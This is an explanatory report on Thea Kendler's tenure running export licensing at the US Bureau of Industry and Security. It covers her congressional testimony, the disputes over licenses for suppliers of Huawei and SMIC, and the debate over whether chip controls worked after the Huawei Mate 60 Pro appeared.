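# Thea Kendler's testimony to Congress and the disputes over chip export licenses

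## Kendler's job, the license process and her appearances before Congress

Thea Rozman Kendler is an American lawyer who served as Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration from December 2021 to January 2025, under President Joe Biden. She ran licensing and rule-writing at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. An export license is government permission for a specific export that the rules otherwise forbid.

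During Kendler's term, BIS greatly expanded its limits on sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them, but Republican members of Congress still accused the bureau of being too lax. They objected most to licenses that let American companies keep supplying two Chinese firms subject to US restrictions: Huawei, which makes telecommunications equipment and phones, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker. The dispute intensified in 2023, when Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an advanced chip made in China. Kendler was one of the officials who testified for BIS before House and Senate committees.

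### From prosecutor to licensing chief

Kendler had worked on export controls for twenty years before she took the post. In the statement she gave at her nomination hearing, *Opening Statement of Thea Dwosh Rozman Kendler* (2021), she said she began this work in private practice in September 2001. She then spent ten years in the BIS chief counsel's office (2004 to 2014, according to *Thea Kendler*, her official Bureau of Industry and Security biography) and seven at the Justice Department, in the section that prosecutes espionage and export crimes. She singled out two of her cases there. In one, Huawei was charged with operating as a criminal enterprise, stealing trade secrets and defrauding banks. The other ended in the extradition of an intelligence officer who had targeted an Ohio aviation company's trade secrets. Freifeld (2021) reported in *Biden nominates Huawei prosecutor for key China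 export post* that the Huawei case also covered the company's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou.

Kendler had helped to prosecute Huawei before her office granted licenses to the company's suppliers. Her earlier role makes it hard to attribute the approvals to sympathy for Huawei, though it doesn't show whether any particular approval was wise.

The Senate confirmed Kendler unanimously on December 14, 2021, and she started on December 20 (Bureau of Industry and Security press release, 2022). The job had lacked a confirmed holder since Richard Ashooh resigned in July 2020 (*Presidential Nominees Join the Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2022). Kendler left in January 2025 (Export Compliance Daily, *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses*, 2025). That April she became a partner at a law firm and co-head of its export controls practice (Mayer Brown, *Former Assistant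 Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration, Thea Kendler*, 2025).

By law, the under secretary who heads BIS has two assistant secretaries. Alan Estevez, a former Pentagon official, held the top post from April 2022. Kendler ran Export Administration, which handles the rules, the licenses and the analysis of whether controls work. Matthew Axelrod ran Export Enforcement, whose special agents and analysts pursue illegal exports. A complaint that the government approved a sale it should have refused therefore concerned Kendler's side of the bureau, while a complaint about smuggling was mostly a matter for Axelrod. Members of Congress often criticized BIS as a whole, or Estevez, so not every such criticism was directed at Kendler.

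### One application, step by step

Suppose an American toolmaker wants to sell a machine to a Chinese chip factory. The company first has to work out whether it needs a license at all, which depends on the item, the buyer and the use. Kendler listed the triggers for China in her *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2023), written for a House hearing that December. Among them:

- any dual-use item that the multilateral export control groups have agreed to control;
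- a large number of ordinary commercial items, if the buyer is military or will put them to a military use;
- any item under BIS jurisdiction, however simple, if the exporter knows it is going to military intelligence or to certain weapons of mass destruction programs;
- any item under BIS jurisdiction going to a party on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign parties to which controlled items may go only with a license.

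If one of these applies, the company files an application with BIS. Kendler expected the company to know by then who every party to the deal was, including middlemen, and what the final user intended to do with the item. She warned that an exporter that had not found this out risked having its application denied or returned.

BIS, part of the Commerce Department, decides license applications jointly with the departments of Defense, Energy and State, through offices that specialize in technology security and nonproliferation. They consider the technology, the country, the buyer, the other parties and the planned use, drawing on public sources, company data and classified intelligence. A central worry is diversion, in which an item goes to a different user or use from the one on the application. Kendler told the House that the departments deny an application where there is "evidence of a substantial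 risk of diversion." She offered processing time as a sign of their care. In 2022, applications involving China took about 90 days on average, compared with 43 for others. Chinese applications therefore got longer scrutiny, though a slow review can still end in a bad decision.

When the four departments disagree about a license, Executive Order 12981 lets them escalate the dispute. One of the main bodies that hears these disputes is the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which Kendler chaired as assistant secretary. A department that still objects can appeal to a cabinet-level board and finally to the president. Project 2025, a conservative plan for the next Republican administration, proposed giving the lead role in these disputes to the under secretary instead of the assistant secretary, Export Compliance Daily reported.

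The extent of the BIS head's authority to intervene in individual cases is disputed. In February 2025, after Kendler had left, a former senior official wrote to senators that the acting under secretary was personally deciding applications on which the departments had already agreed. The official called this a direct violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law under which BIS operates. BIS did not comment. If the official was right about the law, agreement among the departments should normally settle a case without a further decision by the head of BIS.

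The government may approve the sale, often with conditions, or deny it. BIS may also return the application without action, which leaves it undecided and allows the exporter to file again. These returns make licensing statistics hard to interpret. Kendler's 2023 statement, for example, gave a combined figure for denials and returns of about 26 percent of the Chinese applications reviewed in 2022.

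Kendler told senators in July 2024 that "BIS does not take on these tasks alone," according to the transcript in the Senate Banking Committee's *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls* (2024). That was accurate, and it affects how much credit or blame she could fairly take. But she chaired the committee that handled the disputes, and her own staff ran the process from day to day, so shared responsibility only partly answers a critic of the results.

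### The Entity List, Huawei and SMIC

Kendler told a House subcommittee in January 2024 that BIS uses two kinds of control. Technology controls depend on what an item can do and apply to a whole country. End-user controls restrict particular buyers, mainly through the Entity List. She said the list included 787 China-based parties, 303 of them added under Biden (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Protecting Emerging Technologies for Peace and Stability in the Indo-Pacific*, 2024).

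The same four departments, sitting as the End-User Review Committee, decide who goes on the list. They need "specific and articulable facts" showing that a party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or is at significant risk of doing so. All four must agree to remove a party, which mattered when members of Congress asked Kendler about a Chinese police institute that BIS had delisted.

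Exporters can still ship controlled items to a listed party if they get a license, and each entry on the list has its own policy for reviewing applications. Many entries carry a presumption of denial, meaning the departments refuse an application unless there is a strong reason to grant it. Others allow case-by-case review, with no presumption either way, for some or all items.

BIS added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019 with a presumption of denial for license applications. In 2020 it expanded the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to certain goods made abroad with US technology, software or tools. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) explains that the controls then covered any firm that used US technology, software or equipment to produce chips for Huawei. A foundry in Taiwan that used American machines, for example, now needed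 a US license to fill Huawei's orders. Under the 2020 rule, BIS would still review applications case by case for foreign-made items that supported only telecommunications equipment below the 5G level.

SMIC's terms were looser. When BIS listed the company in December 2020, it set a presumption of denial only for items uniquely required to make chips at 10 nanometers and below (smaller numbers mean more advanced manufacturing). It reviewed applications for all other items case by case. An American supplier whose equipment could also be used on older production lines therefore faced no presumption of denial.

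Kendler inherited both policies from the first Trump administration, which somewhat weakens the idea that her office invented a lenient regime for the two firms. But the Biden administration could have tightened the terms, and the departments still had to judge each application.

Another weakness of the list is that it identifies companies by name. Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. BIS never listed Honor, which resumed licensing technology from US firms, according to the Congressional Research Service. Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, told the witnesses in January 2024 that China can set up a startup "as sinless as a newborn babe," and that the United States would have no grounds to sanction it.

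### The October 2022 and October 2023 chip rules

Controls on the technology itself avoid that problem, at least within China, because they apply to every buyer. On October 7, 2022, BIS restricted exports to China of certain chips for advanced computing and AI, items for Chinese supercomputers, and tools essential for making high-end chips. It also required a license for any item going to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips, and for Americans who support such a factory. The threshold for logic chips, which do the computing, was 14 nanometers. New foreign direct product rules extended some of these controls to items made abroad. On October 17, 2023, BIS updated the controls to prevent workarounds. It added a "performance density" test for AI chips, stopped companies with headquarters in China from buying through foreign subsidiaries, and lengthened the list of controlled chipmaking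 equipment.

Kendler told senators in July 2024 that the rules aimed to impede China's ability to develop AI systems for advanced weapons, malicious cyber activity and other military and intelligence work. In her 2023 statement, she said that advanced chips make supercomputing possible, that supercomputing makes advanced AI possible, and that AI can speed up military planning and logistics or help with radar and jamming. She also mentioned the use of facial recognition in human rights abuses.

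China called the rules an attempt to hold back its economy. Kendler replied that BIS had "focused solely" on national security and foreign policy. The word "solely" is hard to defend without some qualification. The Congressional Research Service describes US policy since 2018 as also seeking to keep the American lead in advanced chips and to slow China's development of competitive capabilities in defense, intelligence and other fields. Kendler herself counted promoting American technological leadership among the bureau's duties. The military and commercial aims overlap so much that the dispute may be partly about how to label them.

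### The hearings

Kendler testified at her nomination hearing in 2021 and at no fewer than five hearings once in office.

| Date | Committee | Hearing title | Main matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 21, 2021 | Senate Banking | Nomination hearing | Her career; technology transfer to China |
| May 31, 2023 | Senate Banking | Countering China: Advancing U.S. National Security, Economic Security, and Foreign Policy | Investment in and from China, fentanyl, illicit finance |
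| July 20, 2023 | House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party | The Biden Administration's PRC Strategy | China policy across State, Defense and Commerce |
| December 12, 2023 | House Foreign Affairs, Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee | Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part II | BIS decisions, above all the delisting of the police institute |
| January 17, 2024 | House Foreign Affairs, Indo-Pacific Subcommittee | Protecting Emerging Technologies for Peace and Stability in the Indo-Pacific | Cooperation with allies; the police institute again |
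| July 25, 2024 | Senate Banking | Advancing National Security Through Export Controls, Investment Security, and the Defense Production Act | Export controls, investment screening, defense production |

At her nomination hearing, Kendler pledged to keep sensitive technology from China and said she "wouldn't hesitate" to impose controls without allies if necessary. In office, she usually testified alongside officials from other agencies. The May 2023 panel included two assistant secretaries from the Treasury and covered much more than export controls, according to *Countering China* (2023), a summary by the securities industry's trade association, SIFMA. That July, she testified with officials from State and Defense, according to the witness list in *Witness Testimony* (2023), from the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

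The December 2023 hearing was different because it was entirely about BIS, and Kendler and Axelrod were the announced witnesses. The subcommittee had already held a session on the bureau without inviting it. *House Panel Whips BIS Mule*, from the trade newsletter WTTL, reports that the chairman, Florida Republican Brian Mast, used that session to accuse BIS of permitting the use of American technology against US interests. His remarks concerned the bureau and President Biden, and Kendler was not there to answer them. When she did appear, the questioning centered on the police institute, according to WTTL's *House Panel Grills BIS Leaders*.

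Republicans criticized export controls for different reasons. At the July 2024 hearing, Senator Tim Scott of South Carolina, the committee's senior Republican, complained that the controls were hurting American business. He cited a New York Federal Reserve study that he said had found $130 billion in losses from the chip controls, and he attacked Commerce for revoking firearms makers' export licenses. In her opening statement, Kendler asked for more money for BIS, saying that the license applications it handled were growing more complex.

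## The dispute over licenses for suppliers of Huawei and SMIC

Republicans in Congress concluded from the licensing statistics that BIS was putting trade ahead of security. The bureau approved most applications to sell to China, and they argued that any Chinese company might have to hand over what it bought to the military. The fullest version of this argument is in a December 2023 report by the Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The committee's chairman, Michael McCaul of Texas, had ordered a review of BIS that year. The report was about the bureau as an institution, and much of its evidence came from before Kendler's time.

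### The case against the bureau

The approval rates were high. In 2021, BIS approved nearly 90 percent of applications to send China items on the Commerce Control List, its catalog of goods with possible military uses. The committee's staff put the approval rate for items controlled on national security grounds above 95 percent as of August 2021. They also reported that between January and March 2022, BIS denied only 8 percent of applications involving Chinese parties on the Entity List and approved licenses worth more than $23 billion. VnExpress put the number of approved licenses at 192. Kendler had been in office for less than two weeks when that quarter began, and Estevez had not yet arrived. At the December 2023 hearing, Brian Mast cited a similar denial rate of less than 10 percent.

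Kendler mostly agreed with the critics about the military risk. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" deliberately blurs the line between commercial companies and military programs. She told the House that China's leaders can demand information and help from companies that have "little choice but to agree." But the committee's staff wanted officials to presume that every Chinese buyer will divert what it gets, while Kendler wanted them to weigh the risk of diversion in each case.

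Her approach depends on being able to tell whether buyers keep their promises, and the critics had good evidence on this point. Under a 2004 agreement, American officials have only 180 days after a shipment to request an inspection in China, and China has to accept the request. From 2016 to 2021 they made about 55 checks a year, which covered less than 1.5 percent of the roughly 4,000 active licenses.

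Stephen Coonen spent nearly 14 years as an analyst in the Pentagon office that reviews sensitive exports. In comments that the committee's staff quoted, he called the agreement "an invitation for diversion" and asked why American officials expected Chinese leaders to honor conditions on technology that China's military needs. He wanted BIS to presume denial for every national security item bound for China.

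Coonen also wanted the Operating Committee, which is the first to consider disputed applications, to decide by majority vote, with a tie counting as a denial. Under the existing rules, a career BIS official usually makes the committee's decision, whatever the other departments think. In fiscal year 2019, the departments sent 380 applications to the committee, which decided 179 of them without consensus. In 23 cases the decision went against the majority. BIS therefore overruled the other departments in only a tiny share of all applications, and they could appeal to the higher committee that Kendler later chaired, where the majority decides. The staff objected that five days was too short to prepare an appeal in a complicated case.

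In one case the staff described, Defense joined Commerce in favoring a license for a listed company involved in abuses in Xinjiang. The license went through despite the State Department's concerns and a presumption of denial. Neither the statute nor the regulations define "presumption of denial," and the staff wanted it to mean denial in essentially every case.

The claim about motive has the least support. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of BIS, said the bureau saw itself more as an export promotion agency than as a security regulator. Her view deserves weight because she led the bureau, but an approval rate can't show why officials approved licenses. The Commerce Department OIG (2024), the department's internal watchdog, found that licensing officers' actions during the approval process were "adequate" with respect to the risk from military-civil fusion. Those officers had decided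 24,048 applications for China between fiscal years 2018 and 2022.

### The $100 billion in approvals

The numbers critics quoted most often concern Huawei and SMIC. The full House Foreign Affairs Committee, then under Democratic control, voted in October 2021 to grant McCaul's request to release them, the Deccan Herald reported, although House Republicans usually get the credit. The law firm Foley Hoag's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC* gives the full counts for November 9, 2020 to April 20, 2021.

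| Outcome | Huawei | SMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Applications received | 169 | 206 |
| Approved | 113 ($61.4 billion) | 188 ($41.9 billion) |
| Returned without action | 48 ($29.8 billion) | 17 ($1.2 billion) |
| Denied | 2 ($57.4 million) | 1 ($57.4 million) |

The three outcomes for Huawei add up to 163, which leaves six applications unaccounted for. The widely reported approval rate of 69 percent excludes those six, and including them lowers it to 67 percent. The dollar totals of denied applications for Huawei and SMIC differ by exactly $2, which suggests that one denied application named both companies. If some approved applications also named both, adding the two approval totals would count those licenses twice.

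Kendler made none of these decisions. The period began under President Trump and ended three months into Biden's term, eight months before she took office. Critics still used the totals against the Biden-era bureau. McCaul described the period as "recent" at a February 2023 hearing where Estevez was the BIS witness, according to the transcript in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Combating the Generational Challenge of CCP Aggression* (2023). The committee's *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement* (2024) also mentions the SMIC total.

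The dollar figures measure approved sales, which can exceed actual shipments. BIS stressed at the time that approvals "do not represent actual shipments," as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei, SMIC* (2021). The bureau later explained in *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024) that a license generally lasts four years, that the exporter estimates in advance how much it will sell, and that many exporters never use the full amount.

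The foreign direct product rule inflates the values further. Suppose an American company sells test equipment to a foreign manufacturer and knows that the manufacturer will use it on products for Huawei. The company needs a license and has to state the equipment's value, even though Huawei never receives it. The rule also covered ordinary foreign-made consumer goods. BIS said approved items included office furniture, exercise equipment and touchscreen sensors.

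BIS chose those examples itself, and they are especially harmless ones. Foley Hoag noted that, according to BIS, semiconductors made up nearly half of the less strictly controlled items in the 2021 data. BIS added that in many cases neither Huawei nor SMIC was the end user.

The committee's own report gives reason for caution about the $100 billion figure. To argue that a ban would cost little, the staff wrote that licensed exports of controlled items to China were worth only $1.5 billion in 2021. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Huawei total covers foreign-made goods and items outside the Commerce Control List. Still, the gap between them suggests that approvals are a poor measure of what China received.

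BIS later published totals for all Chinese parties on the Entity List from 2018 to 2023. The four departments reviewed 3,934 applications and approved 2,641 of them, worth about $335 billion. They denied, revoked or returned the other 1,293, worth $545 billion, or about a third of the applications and 62 percent of the total value. These totals reflect better on the bureau than the 2021 snapshot, but I would treat them with caution because the same sale may appear in both the returns and the approvals if an exporter refiled a returned application.

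### Gallagher's request for a vote

Kendler faced questions about Huawei on July 20, 2023. Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican and chair of the House Select Committee on China, complained that new controls were stuck in "interagency purgatory" and that the administration had sacrificed them to ease tensions with Beijing. He wanted a ban on technology exports to Huawei.

Ely Ratner, the Defense Department's witness, answered that the administration was still waiting for information about what such a ban would cost. Kendler said the policy was already clear and that "absolutely no advanced technology is permitted under our regulations." She added that the October 2022 chip rules covered technology used by companies like Huawei across all of China, and that this was perhaps "even more effective than an entity-specific listing." Gallagher was not satisfied and said he hoped her agency would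 ask the End-User Review Committee to vote on denying Huawei all US technology. Export Compliance Daily reported the exchange in *Lawmakers Call for More China, Huawei Controls*.

Gallagher asked about all technology, but Kendler answered only about advanced technology, and her answer depends on where "advanced" begins. According to the House committee, Huawei faced a presumption of denial only for items that could support 5G. Chips for 4G phones fell below that threshold, and Huawei could still build a business on them. Kendler had a point about sector-wide rules, but they cover only technology above a set threshold. The government could also have imposed a full ban on one company, which would have covered everything it bought.

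Gallagher picked the right agency, since, according to the committee's report, only the Commerce chair can bring a listing to a vote. But changing an existing entry requires all four departments to agree, and Ratner's answer suggests that Defense was not ready to vote yes.

Other Republicans on the panel went further. Blaine Luetkemeyer of Missouri said "we've got to stop everything going to China." Kendler replied that there was much room for trade that doesn't harm national security, and that some American companies use profits from China to pay for research at home.

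### Kendler's figures and the applications nobody files

Kendler's own statistics covered all of China, not just the Entity List.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| China applications reviewed | 5,064 | 4,494 |
| Denied or returned | about 26% | about 30% |
| Average review time, China | about 90 days | about 92 days |
| Average review time, elsewhere | 43 days | about 31 days |

She gave the 2023 figures in her written statement for the Senate Banking Committee in July 2024. The rise in the rate of denials and returns, from 26 to 30 percent, comes mostly from a fall in applications rather than a tougher policy. The percentages work out to roughly 1,320 denials and returns in 2022 and 1,350 in 2023, while approvals fell by about 600.

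Combining denials with returns also makes the bureau look stricter than the denial rate alone would. BIS returns an application that has a crucial deficiency the bureau can't fix. Foley Hoag's lawyers thought that exporters also sometimes ask for their applications back when they sense opposition. So some returns are effectively refusals and others are paperwork problems, but the combined rate counts them together.

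Kendler's main defense was that the statistics leave out sales for which companies never sought a license. In both years she told Congress that US companies generally "do not waste time or resources applying for licenses they know will be denied." BIS publishes its review policy for each listed party, so an exporter can usually guess its chances. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, had made the same point in February 2023. Foley Hoag's lawyers, who had no stake in defending BIS, also thought it likely.

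Suppose, using invented numbers, that American companies are considering 200 sales to restricted Chinese buyers. Their lawyers advise that 100 have no chance of approval, so the companies drop those and file license applications for the other 100. The departments approve 72, deny 8 and return 20, and the companies don't file again.

| Measure (invented numbers) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
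| Applications denied | 8 of 100 | 8% |
| Applications denied or returned | 28 of 100 | 28% |
| Planned sales stopped | 128 of 200 | 64% |

A critic could correctly cite 8 percent, and a BIS official could correctly cite 28 percent. The 64 percent figure can't be verified because nobody counts the sales that companies abandon before applying for a license. If companies had abandoned only 10, the controls would have stopped 38 of 110 sales, or about 35 percent, and the official statistics would be the same.

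I think Kendler's argument works as a reply to the critics but not as evidence that BIS was strict. Exporters who know the rules will mostly file applications that meet them, so you'd expect a high approval rate whether the rules are tight or loose. She pointed out that applications for China fell 26.2 percent in 2022 and another 10.7 percent in 2023. Companies may have been holding back applications, but demand may also have weakened, or Chinese customers may have found other suppliers.

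All of these rates count an office chair the same as a machine for making chips. They don't account for the goods' value or sensitivity, and they don't show whether any ended up in a weapon. To judge whether BIS was too lenient, you'd need to know which items it approved for which buyers, and what happened to the items afterward. Because there were few inspections in China, the government itself often couldn't determine what happened to them.

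### The cost of saying no

Some members of Congress worried instead that the controls harmed American companies. At the July 2024 hearing, Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, asked Kendler about the New York Fed study that Tim Scott had cited. Britt said that when the United States imposes controls alone, they cost American companies revenue and stock market value and push Chinese firms to develop the technology themselves. The $130 billion that Scott cited was a fall in the market value of affected suppliers, so it reflects investors' expectations rather than a count of lost sales.

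Kendler didn't dispute the study. She said that BIS struggles with this balance every day, that national security comes first, and that American technological leadership is part of it. She compared controls without allies to "damming half the river" and said they could lead foreign manufacturers to design American parts out of their products. Her answer was reasonable, but it didn't give Britt a way to tell when a control does more harm than good.

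Delays also hurt exporters, because Chinese customers can buy from other suppliers while a license application is pending. In 2023, decisions took about three times as long for sales to China as for sales elsewhere.

### Chip licensing in 2026

The dispute continued after Kendler left, with the parties' roles partly reversed. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. The next month, BIS replaced its presumption of denial for chips of that class with case-by-case review.

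By the summer of 2026, senators were complaining about both leniency and delay in licensing. One Senate Banking Committee letter to Jeffrey Kessler, the new head of BIS, defended a rule under which chip foundries such as Taiwan's TSMC must presume that advanced chips need an export license unless the foundry carries out certain checks. The letter said the rule made it much harder for companies like Huawei to divert AI chips from TSMC. On July 29, the committee's senior minority member wrote to Kessler and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about reports that BIS had stopped issuing licenses on time (Senate Banking Committee (2026)).

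## The Huawei Mate 60 Pro and whether the controls were working

On August 29, 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed its main processor, the Kirin 9000S, and SMIC manufactured it in China at 7 nanometers, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. US controls on Chinese production of logic chips began at 14 nanometers, so SMIC was working well past the limit BIS had set. TRT World's *Chip wars* reported that industry analysts already knew SMIC had the know-how, but that few expected it to make such chips on a commercial scale for a phone.

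Members of Congress worried mainly about AI. More advanced generations of chip technology fit more transistors into the same area, and AI chips need tens of billions of them. Taiwan's TSMC used a 7-nanometer process to make Nvidia's A100, one of the AI chips that the October 2022 rules kept out of China. An AI chip is much larger than a phone processor, so each defect wastes more silicon, and a factory that can make phone processors can't necessarily make AI chips. But the chip analysts interviewed in Zhang and Schneider's *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls* (2023) said that moving from one to the other might be easier than policymakers thought.

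### Making a 7-nanometer chip with older machines

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength short enough to print the finest patterns in one exposure. SMIC had only the previous kind, which uses deep ultraviolet light with a longer wavelength. To print finer details with these machines, a factory splits one pattern across several masks and exposes and etches the wafer separately for each. The extra steps take time and tend to lower the yield (the share of chips that work), because small misalignments ruin chips.

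None of this was new in 2023. TSMC made its first 7-nanometer chips the same way, and SMIC had access to the same technology, according to *Huawei's chip triumph is proof that US tech war on China*, an opinion article in the South China Morning Post. The article adds that evidence of SMIC producing chips below 14 nanometers had already emerged in 2022.

The chip's cost and production volume were uncertain. Kirk Yang, a technology analyst, told Fortune (2023) that with older equipment "you're probably losing money on every chip you make." CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip* suggested that phones with the new chip might be only a small fraction of Huawei's sales. But Burn Lin, a former TSMC vice-president, thought SMIC could make 5-nanometer chips with the machines it had, according to the South China Morning Post's *Huawei,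 SMIC chip advances cannot be stopped by 'futile' US sanctions*.

### The Republicans' seven demands

Michael McCaul was saying by September 6 that SMIC appeared to have broken American rules. On September 14, he, Mike Gallagher and eight other House Republicans wrote to Alan Estevez, the head of BIS. Three of the other signers soon had Kendler in front of them as a witness: Brian Mast, Young Kim and Ann Wagner. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) letter, they told the Commerce Department to:

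- create a sanctions authority for Chinese companies that flout US technology controls, and use it to impose full blocking sanctions on SMIC and Huawei;
- bar imports of SMIC's chips, particularly those that pose a security risk;
- put both companies and all their subsidiaries on the Entity List, with a foreign direct product rule attached;
- deny every license application for Huawei, its subsidiaries and its spin-offs, such as Honor;
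- deny every application for SMIC, whatever generation of chip the item is for;
- revoke all existing licenses for both companies;
- pursue criminal charges against their executives.

They also asked for a briefing by September 28 from BIS and the other three departments that review licenses.

The signers wrote that BIS had granted licenses worth "hundreds of billions of dollars" to companies under Communist Party control, such as SMIC. That figure fits the total BIS later reported for all Chinese parties on the Entity List, though not for SMIC alone.

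### Who was at fault

The signers treated the chip as evidence that SMIC had broken the rules and that the rules were too weak. Both could be true, but different people would be to blame for each. It's also possible that SMIC made the chip with machines it had bought legally.

The argument that SMIC broke the rules starts from its dependence on American technology. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that it was unclear whether SMIC had the license it would need to supply Huawei. The committee's Republican staff wrote in their December 2023 report that the chip "almost certainly required the use of U.S. origin technology" and should count as a violation. That is a reasonable inference from the chip itself, but McCaul's letters didn't identify a particular machine or shipment that broke the law. If SMIC did break the law, the fault lies with SMIC and perhaps with export enforcement, which Matthew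 Axelrod ran.

The case for legal purchases is also strong. Estevez later told Congress that SMIC "did access tools before" BIS updated its controls in October 2023. But the phone went on sale in August 2023, so SMIC must have had any machine used to make its first chips before the update anyway. Whether Kendler's licensing staff were involved depends on when SMIC got the tools. If it got them before October 2022, when the first broad controls took effect, her staff had no part in it, except for items that already needed a license under SMIC's 2020 listing. If it got them in the following year, her staff and the other departments may well have approved the sales. Fuller (2023) took the second view in *Tech War or Phony War?*, and of all the criticisms, his is the most closely related to Kendler's own job. He found American licensing of chipmaking equipment "surprisingly loose" after October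 2022 and traced the Mate 60 Pro chip directly to it.

Even if SMIC bought a machine legally, the foreign direct product rule could still require a license for the chips it made for Huawei on that machine.

Most of the evidence that the rules had a gap comes from SMIC's terms on the Entity List. In December 2020, McCaul and Senator Marco Rubio warned the Trump administration that the listing might do little to restrict SMIC, because its presumption of denial covered so few items. By November 2024, McCaul was complaining that only SMIC South, the company's most advanced production line, faced a presumption of denial. BIS could refuse to license a tool for SMIC South and then approve the same tool for a neighboring SMIC plant. McCaul cited research by the consultancy SemiAnalysis that a "wafer bridge" for moving wafers connected the two.

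Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis thought the government had ignored such loopholes because industry insiders profited from selling tools to China. He may have been right about the loopholes, but his claim about motives is much harder to prove. Officials of both administrations would share the blame for such a gap, including Kendler, who led rule-writing under Biden.

### What Kendler said before and after the phone

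On July 20, 2023, 40 days before the phone came out, Kendler described the October 2022 computing rule as "extremely effective" in limiting China's use of AI and supercomputing for its military, according to the summary in SIFMA's *House Select Committee on the CCP* (2023). At the same hearing, she assured Gallagher that the regulations permitted "absolutely no advanced technology" for Huawei. The phone showed that Huawei could get an advanced chip despite the rules, which made her claim about effectiveness harder to accept. It didn't prove her assurance to Gallagher false, because she was describing what the rules allowed.

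In her next major statement, written testimony to Mast's House subcommittee on December 12, 2023, Kendler said that the bureau's actions "already are having an impact" in China. As evidence, she said that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's only maker of lithography machines, had made no major advance beyond 90-nanometer equipment, and that SMIC had removed 14-nanometer manufacturing from the list of services on its website. She did not mention Huawei or the Mate 60 Pro.

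The evidence about lithography was good, and it suggested that China still couldn't replace the foreign machines its best factories depended on. Fuller, who was much more critical of the licensing, agreed that China had made little progress in lithography. SMIC's website was weak evidence, because a company under American sanctions has an obvious reason to stop advertising services that attract attention. SMIC was already making a more advanced chip for a phone on sale in China, so its list of services was a poor guide to what it could make.

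Kendler addressed the phone at the hearing. "Neither the performance nor yields may match the market of the device," she told the members, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US officials doubt China's SMIC foundry can produce enough 7nm chips*. She said the chip performed worse than what Huawei had years earlier, and concluded that the controls were "meaningful in slowing China's advanced technology acquisition." The phone still worried her department as well as Congress, she said, according to van Gerven's *Official*. The exchange got little attention, perhaps because most of the questions that day were about the Chinese police institute.

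Kendler was right about performance. The Kirin 9000S closely resembles the Kirin 9000 of 2020 but runs at lower speeds. TSMC made the older chip on its 5-nanometer line in Taiwan, so her comparison shows what Huawei lost when the United States cut it off from TSMC under the 2020 rule, before she took office. It is little help in judging whether the October 2022 rules slowed SMIC, because that depends on how much progress SMIC would have made without them.

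Her point about yields was more relevant, but she put it cautiously ("may"), and evidence soon suggested that the phone was not a one-off. Tom's Hardware noted that Huawei planned to sell tens of millions of smartphones in 2023 and 2024. Fortune (2024) reported in April that the consultancy TechInsights had taken apart Huawei's next phone, the Pura 70, and found a newer processor, the Kirin 9010. TechInsights had "high confidence" that SMIC had made it with the same 7-nanometer process. We can't infer the yield from a second phone, but SMIC was evidently able to keep production going.

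Kendler's best-known line from this period came on January 17, 2024, when Wagner asked her and a State Department official where the biggest gaps were "in the Indo-Pacific" in protecting critical technologies. Kendler replied that there was room to improve but that "there are no big gaps," and then that she "would not identify big gaps." She meant the controls' coverage of the White House's 19 categories of critical technology, and Wagner's next example of a gap was undersea cables. Nobody at the hearing mentioned Huawei or the phone, so the quotation can't fairly be treated as her judgment of either, though it was a confident claim to make less than five months after the phone appeared.

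Eliot Kang, the State Department official beside her, was more open about the problem, though only in passing. While explaining why fentanyl shipments might take time to fall, he compared them to advanced chips that kept "popping up in Chinese companies" after the United States had restricted them. He attributed this to delays before controls take effect and to stock that had already shipped.

### From "strongest action possible" to revoked licenses

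Kendler's superiors also alternated between alarm and reassurance. Raimondo called the phone "incredibly disturbing" in October 2023. *US Commerce Secretary Vows 'Strongest Action' on Huawei Chip Issue* (Xie, 2023) reported that she promised the "strongest action possible" on December 11, the day before Kendler's House testimony. The following April she made essentially the same argument Kendler had made in December, telling CBS that the chip was years behind American ones and that this showed "the export controls are working," according to BusinessWorld's *US commerce secretary downplays chip in advanced Huawei phone*.

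At a hearing on March 21, 2024, McCaul asked Estevez whether SMIC had violated the export rules. "Potentially, yes," Estevez answered, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China's SMIC 'Potentially' Violated US Export Controls, BIS Leader Says*. He would not say whether BIS was investigating the company, although the bureau had announced a probe into the chip the previous September. McCaul said he thought SMIC had broken the law, and called 7-nanometer chips the "gateway" to AI.

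Estevez also offered two reasons not to panic. He said that SMIC's process had such a low yield that no commercial company could sustain it, and that its tools "will ossify over time." The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because China's government had reportedly put Huawei and SMIC at the center of a national effort to become self-reliant in chips, so SMIC didn't necessarily have to make a profit on the chips. The second was a prediction that could be checked against later events. Machines wear out, and SMIC would need foreign parts and service to keep many of its tools running.

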